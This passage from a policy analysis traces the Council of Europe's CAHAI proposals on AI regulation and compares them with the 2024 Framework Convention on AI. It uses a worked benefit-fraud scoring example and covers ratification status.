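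The hardest part was measuring harm to democracy and the rule of law, which have fewer precise legal standards than human rights. In May 2021, the Policy Development Group welcomed the idea of using human rights as proxies, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. For example, a system that deters people from demonstrating restricts freedom of assembly and so probably harms democracy too. Delegates were more doubtful about a proposal to include benchmarks that classified countries by their respect for these values.

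The secretariat asked the Alan Turing Institute to turn the outline into something practical. The institute's David Leslie, who was also the British member of CAHAI's Bureau, presented the 355-page Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework (HUDERAF) in October 2021. According to the Council of Europe, the group took note of the framework without adopting it and left its further development to CAHAI's successor. Leslie said the document would change over time.

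CAHAI wanted HUDERIA to be a non-binding model. It did not give a single explicit reason, but several of its recommendations suggest why: a treaty should not contain detailed technical rules, and requiring developers to carry out separate assessments for the Council of Europe and their national regulator would be needlessly expensive. The Legal Frameworks Group distinguished the duty to assess impacts from the method used. According to the Council of Europe's report, its members agreed in November that the treaty should include an impact assessment but not necessarily this model. This partly met the wishes of the 79% who had wanted binding assessments. The adopted paper was less clear, since it called the assessment an element of the "overall legal framework", which could also include non-binding texts.

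### A benefit-fraud score under the proposed rules

Suppose a city buys software that gives each of its 20,000 benefit claimants a fraud score. The city suspends payments to the 1,000 people with the highest scores while officials investigate them. Of all the claimants, 400 are committing fraud. The software flags 300 of them, so the other 700 people it flags are innocent.

The treaty would cover the city and the company that supplies the software. The initial review would almost certainly lead to a full HUDERIA, because the system affects poor people's income on a large scale. In the first step, the assessors might identify risks to private life, equal treatment and fair procedure.

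In the second step, they find that 350 of the 700 innocent people are in one district, where only 5,000 of the claimants live. If fraud is equally common everywhere, the software wrongly flags about 7% of honest claimants there and 2.4% elsewhere. In the third, they learn that the officials cannot see why a score is high and that the company's contract does not require it to tell them. In the fourth, the city removes postcodes from the data, changes the contract and stops suspending payments before an official has examined the case. It then tests the software again, because other data may still indicate where a claimant lives.

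The money that the city saves would not count in its favour during the assessment. The city would have to justify the system separately, by showing that it had a legal basis and was necessary and proportionate.

The system also resembles the social scoring that CAHAI considered banning, since a score can cut off an essential service. But if the city's changes reduce the risk enough, the conditions for a ban are not met, and the system would probably remain legal as a high-risk use.

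A woman whose payments stop would have a right to learn that software had informed the decision, to have a person review the decision and to challenge it before a national authority. The city might refuse to explain her score, arguing that this would help fraudsters avoid detection. CAHAI allowed such exceptions without saying how strong the reasons had to be. The whistle-blower rules would protect an employee of the company who reported that the software treated one district unfairly. Journalists could learn from a public register that the system existed, but CAHAI proposed registers only for a possible additional text on the public sector, and that text might not be binding.

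### Changes since the feasibility study

A year earlier, CAHAI had leaned towards a treaty without committing itself. On this point the members became much firmer. On several others they became more cautious:

| Subject | December 2020 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | "Likely" a mix of binding and non-binding parts | A binding treaty, with additional texts where needed |
| Red lines | States could act before the evidence was complete | A ban only after an objective finding of unacceptable risk, and if nothing else works equally well |
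| Individual rights | Specific rights attached to each of nine principles | Direct rights "where feasible and necessary", combined with duties for states |
| Human review | The reviewer needs enough time and the power to override the system | "Adequate" review, with exceptions |
| Civil liability | Ministers to decide; equal protection for victims if included | Further study of whether states need a common approach |
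| International monitoring | Too early to choose a body | A committee of the parties |

The later paper is more cautious partly because it was a list of subjects for negotiators, while the feasibility study was a policy analysis with room for detail. The study had not proposed absolute bans either, but the position on red lines did change in substance. The study's precautionary approach was meant for uncertain cases, which are the ones where a state would struggle to meet the new test. The later paper's examples also left out covert manipulation, which the study had named as a candidate for a ban.

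CAHAI worried that new individual rights could duplicate or fragment human rights law, so it wanted to adapt existing rights to AI only where careful examination showed that they gave too little protection. The members still favoured some new direct rights, and the list of safeguards contains several. They also dropped the study's restriction of one right to "solely" automated decisions, so the benefit claimant would keep her right to a review even if an official had approved the software's recommendation. But they did not repeat the study's conditions for a meaningful review, which were meant to deal with officials who approve every recommendation.

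CAHAI was more cautious on liability than the respondents, 60% of whom wanted a specific regime for AI and 30% of whom had no opinion. In June, Valcke and Villa reported that the Legal Frameworks Group had already ruled out an obligation to make developers and users criminally liable. They asked the plenary whether states should have to establish civil liability. The final paper stated that the matter deserved further study.

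### Disagreements over the final text

Some of the cautious wording came from the last meetings of the working groups. In November, the Legal Frameworks Group debated whether to give any examples of red lines. Some members had raised the targeting of children, but the group settled on more general examples it could agree on, namely certain uses of biometrics and social scoring. Russia still reserved its position on the paragraph. At the same meeting, the members added the procedure for lifting bans. They also made this part of the text stricter by deleting "significant" before "risk" throughout, since any risk could in principle cause harm.

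Dual use was difficult because the same system can move between military and civilian use during its life. Some delegations wanted to leave the question to the Committee of Ministers. Russia reserved its position on this question as well, and on a reference to the environmental sustainability of AI, which Strojin had urged the group to consider. Delegations also disagreed over the term "gender equality", which one delegation wanted to replace with "equality between men and women". Strojin and the secretariat pointed out that CAHAI's own terms of reference used the original term.

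The Policy Development Group was divided over HUDERIA in October. Some delegations wanted each state to decide what an impact assessment should contain, but most members disagreed. The group then unanimously approved the HUDERIA chapter and another on AI in the public sector. After the meeting, Russia told the secretariat that it could not support either chapter, but both remained in the adopted paper.

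The Legal Frameworks Group also argued over the word "functional", which an earlier draft had used to describe the independence of national supervisory authorities. The word could mean that they would be independent only in their daily work and not from the government more generally. The members removed it, and Russia reserved its position because of the removal. The text that CAHAI adopted a month later calls for "independence and impartiality in performing their functions", which is close to the earlier wording.

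## Strojin's public statements and what the 2024 treaty kept

While CAHAI was at work, Strojin explained it to outside audiences several times, but few of his own words are on record. He gave the Council of Europe short video interviews, including one of about three and a half minutes on the outcome of the second plenary, according to the listing *Ad hoc committee on artificial intelligence (CAHAI) of the Council of Europe*. On 20 January 2021 he presented the conclusions of the feasibility study at an online conference that the German government organised during its presidency of the Committee of Ministers, according to the Council of Europe's *Human Rights in the Era of AI* (2021). Istanbul Bilgi University's longer *Report on the Presidency of Germany CoE's Online Event* (2021) lists the main points of the debate but attributes none of them to him. The Center for AI and Digital Policy,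 an American research group, announced a live question-and-answer session with Strojin and Merve Hickok for 2 June 2021, but the announcement contains none of his answers (CAIDP, 2021).

*AI Regulation* (Strojin, 2021), a set of slides for the Bled eConference in Slovenia on 28 June 2021, is the fullest record of Strojin's public statements from these years. He told his audience that existing law already applied to AI but had gaps and protected people unevenly. He said only that the soft-law approach, which includes ethics codes, "has major limitations". His main example was human dignity, which he took to include a right to refuse to deal with an AI system where doing so could harm that dignity. All of this came from the feasibility study, so the slides are evidence of what he chose to present, not of an independent opinion. His subtitle, "Emerging binding legal instruments", was firmer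 than the study, but the foreign ministers had reaffirmed the aim of a binding instrument five weeks earlier.

### Rights that nobody can enforce

Strojin's own views are easier to find in *Copyright in light of generative AI*, an article he wrote in 2023, when he was vice-chair of CAI, for *Counterpoint*, a magazine for European literary translators. The article deals mainly with the text and images that companies use to train their models. OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it used for GPT-4 or where the data came from. Strojin thought such secrecy made it difficult, if not impossible, to find out whether training data was legal.

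Strojin used EU copyright law to show why a right on paper may not be enough. The law lets developers copy protected works for text and data mining unless the copyright holder opts out. A translator who opts out but suspects that a company has used her work anyway, for example, cannot see the copying and has no obvious legal basis for demanding access to the training data. Strojin took this difficulty from a study for the European Commission. CAHAI had found that gaps in procedure can stop people from enforcing rights they already have, and Strojin himself applied that finding to copyright.

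He also worried that if generated text became a good enough substitute for human writing, authors could lose their income to models trained on their books, and culture could suffer. He concluded that lawmakers should re-examine the balance they had struck between access to data and creators' interests, but he did not propose a specific rule.

In the article, Strojin also described the technology industry as a vocal advocate of its own interests, and authors as fragmented and often unaware that their work mattered to AI development. He wrote that future legislation could depend on principles or on "different perceptions, priorities and lobbying abilities". He soon made a similar point about the treaty he was helping to negotiate.

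### From CAHAI to CAI

CAI took over from CAHAI in 2022. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that CAI's terms of reference gave it the power to "establish an international negotiation process", which CAHAI had lacked. Besides Strojin, the AI researcher Marko Grobelnik represented Slovenia in both committees.

The Committee of Ministers settled one question that CAHAI had left open when it instructed CAI to draft a framework convention. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the ministers gave this instruction after taking note of the paper on possible elements, and they wanted the convention to contain "general common principles" and be "conducive to innovation". This made a treaty of detailed rights and duties unlikely from the start, regardless of what delegations later demanded.

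The participants in the negotiations also changed. Russia, which had reserved its position on several parts of CAHAI's final paper, was no longer a member of the Council of Europe. The remaining 46 members negotiated with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Argentina. Another 68 participants came from civil society, business and universities. Louise Riondel, CAI's co-secretary, writes in the Ljubljana conference proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (eds. Sancin, Kovič Dine et al., 2024), that there were ten plenaries over two years. The negotiators unanimously agreed on a draft on 14 March 2024, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May.

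In an abstract written that March for the same proceedings, Strojin compared the treaty with the EU's AI Act. He argued that both had started from similar ideas: rules that apply across sectors, do not depend on a particular technology and become stricter as the risk rises. He wrote that technology, commercialisation, "constitutional and political organization, and various strategic interests" had then influenced both during the negotiations, but he did not name any provision that had changed as a result. Comparing CAHAI's proposals with the treaty is one way to check this claim.

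### The proposals and the articles

The treaty is No. 225 in the series that the Council of Europe (2024) publishes. Its provisions compare with the paper of December 2021 as follows:

| Subject | CAHAI | Framework Convention on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered | States choose how to address the risks (Article 3) | Weakened |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded (Article 3) | Kept |
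| National security | Left to later discussions | States need not apply the treaty (Article 3) | Settled as an exemption |
| Direct rights of individuals | Some, where existing rights fall short | Duties for states only | Dropped |
| Bans | Possible, with two examples | States assess the need (Article 16) | Weakened |
| Human review | A right in the public sector, with exceptions | General procedural safeguards (Article 15) | Weakened |
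| Whistle-blowers | Protected | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Civil liability | Further study | General duty of accountability (Article 9) | Still open |
| Supervision | National authorities suggested; a committee of the parties | National oversight required; a Conference of the Parties | Kept, partly strengthened |
| HUDERIA | Non-binding model | Binding duty to manage risks (Article 16), with separate guidance | Kept |

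### Companies and national security

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The state can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The duty to address risks and impacts is binding, but the Council of Europe says that it does not necessarily require new legislation and that voluntary measures can count.

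Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. If a bank in each country used the same software to refuse a loan, the Norwegian customer could expect the treaty's rules on transparency and remedies to apply. The Ukrainian customer's protection would depend on which measures the government considered appropriate. Those measures may well turn out to be strict, but the treaty does not guarantee it.

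CAHAI had left national security to the negotiators, so the treaty's national security exemption did not reverse any CAHAI proposal. The exemption is still broad, because a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

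The negotiators dealt with dual-use systems, a question that had divided CAHAI, by looking at the purpose of each use. If a mountain rescue service uses image-recognition software to find hikers, the treaty applies, even if an army uses the same software to find targets. This approach is workable, but it is less helpful when the purpose is disputed, for example when police use facial recognition at a demonstration and the government describes the protesters as a security threat.

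### What happens to the benefit claimant

The treaty contains almost no rights that a person could invoke directly. Most articles oblige each state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its existing laws sufficient can keep them. The Council of Europe states that no provision is meant to create new human rights. CAHAI was also wary of creating new rights, but it wanted some.

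In the case of the woman whose benefits stopped because of a fraud score, the treaty's full obligations would cover both the city and its software supplier. The state would have to ensure that she could complain to a competent authority, and that information about the system was documented and, "where appropriate and applicable", available to her in enough detail to contest the decision. This is quite close to what CAHAI wanted, but the city could cite the qualification and argue that an explanation would help fraudsters.

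Her position is weaker on notification and human review. The notification rule covers people who interact with an AI system and might take it for a human. It would help her if she had been talking to a chatbot, but not if an official had sent her a letter based on a hidden score. She would also have no express right to have a person review the decision. Article 15 provides for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights, and a state could include human review among them. But these guarantees depend on the national and international law that already applies to her. The treaty would give no specific protection to an employee of the supplier who exposed the bias.

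The treaty may also exclude software that follows rules written by a programmer, which CAHAI's feasibility study covered. The treaty uses the OECD's 2023 definition, under which an AI system "infers" how to produce its output, and the explanatory report distinguishes such systems from simpler software based only on human-made rules. If city officials had written the scoring formula themselves (say, two points for a recent change of address and three for an undeclared bank account), the treaty might not apply, even if the formula treated one district just as badly.

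### Bans and research

Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The negotiators dropped CAHAI's two examples of such uses, biometric surveillance and social scoring. CAHAI had wanted international agreement on red lines, but under Article 16 two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply.

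However, the treaty leaves states freer to impose bans than CAHAI would have, because it omits the strict conditions that the 2021 paper had attached to them. A government can more easily ban emotion recognition if it wants to, but it is under little pressure to do so.

The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, however, its design and development must in principle comply with the treaty. CAHAI had wanted to cover development and had considered extending bans to research.

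### Supervision and HUDERIA

The clearest gain is in national supervision. CAHAI had only suggested that the drafters consider independent authorities, whereas the treaty requires effective oversight. Article 26 requires the oversight bodies to act independently and impartially and to have the powers, expertise and resources they need. States must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot penalise a state that does too little.

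HUDERIA developed much as CAHAI had intended. Article 16 of the treaty creates a binding duty to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, without prescribing a method. CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology separately in November 2024, as non-binding guidance. It consists of an analysis of the context, consultation of the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Unlike CAHAI's outline, it makes consultation a separate step. At a session in May 2025, CAI's new chair, Mario Hernández-Ramos, presented the treaty and the guidance together, according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

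### Was Strojin right about the interests?

The provisions on companies and national security fit his assessment best. CAHAI had wanted to cover private companies, and no technical feature of AI explains why the treaty should let states treat them differently from public authorities. Constitutional differences may partly explain this. In the United States, for instance, constitutional rights mostly restrain the government rather than companies, so a clause that separates the two suits American law better. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it covers public and private actors.

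Other changes are weaker evidence, because the ministers had asked for general principles before the negotiators wrote any articles, and CAHAI itself had already retreated on liability, red lines and new rights. Comparing two texts also doesn't show which delegation asked for a change or why. Strojin was well placed to know, but he did not name the interests.

In his *Counterpoint* article, Strojin noted that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mentioned copyright only in passing, and then to protect developers. In 2022 the EU's member governments proposed a category of general AI with much lighter obligations. In June 2023, after the public had begun using generative AI, the European Parliament moved in the opposite direction and asked developers to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish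 a summary of their training content.

### The case against the treaty and the defence

As the negotiations neared their end, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, Dunja Mijatović, called for "unambiguous obligations" that would protect people from violations by public and private actors. She also wanted any exemption from the treaty to have a legal basis and to be necessary and proportionate. The negotiators gave her only part of what she asked for. Under the explanatory report, a security measure that interferes with human rights must meet such conditions, because existing human rights treaties require it. But a state can exempt the measure from the AI treaty, including its duties on documentation, risk management and reporting, without showing that the exemption is necessary.

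Civil society groups made similar complaints. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, who had represented non-governmental organisations in CAHAI, told Reuters in September 2024 that the obligations were so broad and so full of caveats that she doubted their legal certainty and enforceability. The explanatory report partly supports her view, since it allows states to implement the treaty through guidance and other non-binding measures. The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee, however, welcomed the draft and stressed that legal regulation was necessary (Ævarsdóttir, 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

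The official reason for the treaty's flexibility is that the parties have different legal systems and traditions and that people use AI in too many contexts for uniform rules. Under the explanatory report, governments that start with a lighter approach to companies are also expected to develop it over time. Supporters can plausibly add that a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries, because some non-European states would have found it harder to accept a treaty that obliged every party to regulate private companies in full. This argument does not appear in the report.

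The signatures partly support it. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states outside the EU. The EU itself also signed, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Those five are fewer than half of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty, but they include some of the most important countries for AI development.

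Ratification, which binds a state, has been much slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). As of 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database listed no other ratification. Like Norway, the EU chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. It declared that it would do so through its existing AI Act.

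The treaty enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four more parties must ratify before the treaty binds anyone, including three member states, since the EU is not one.
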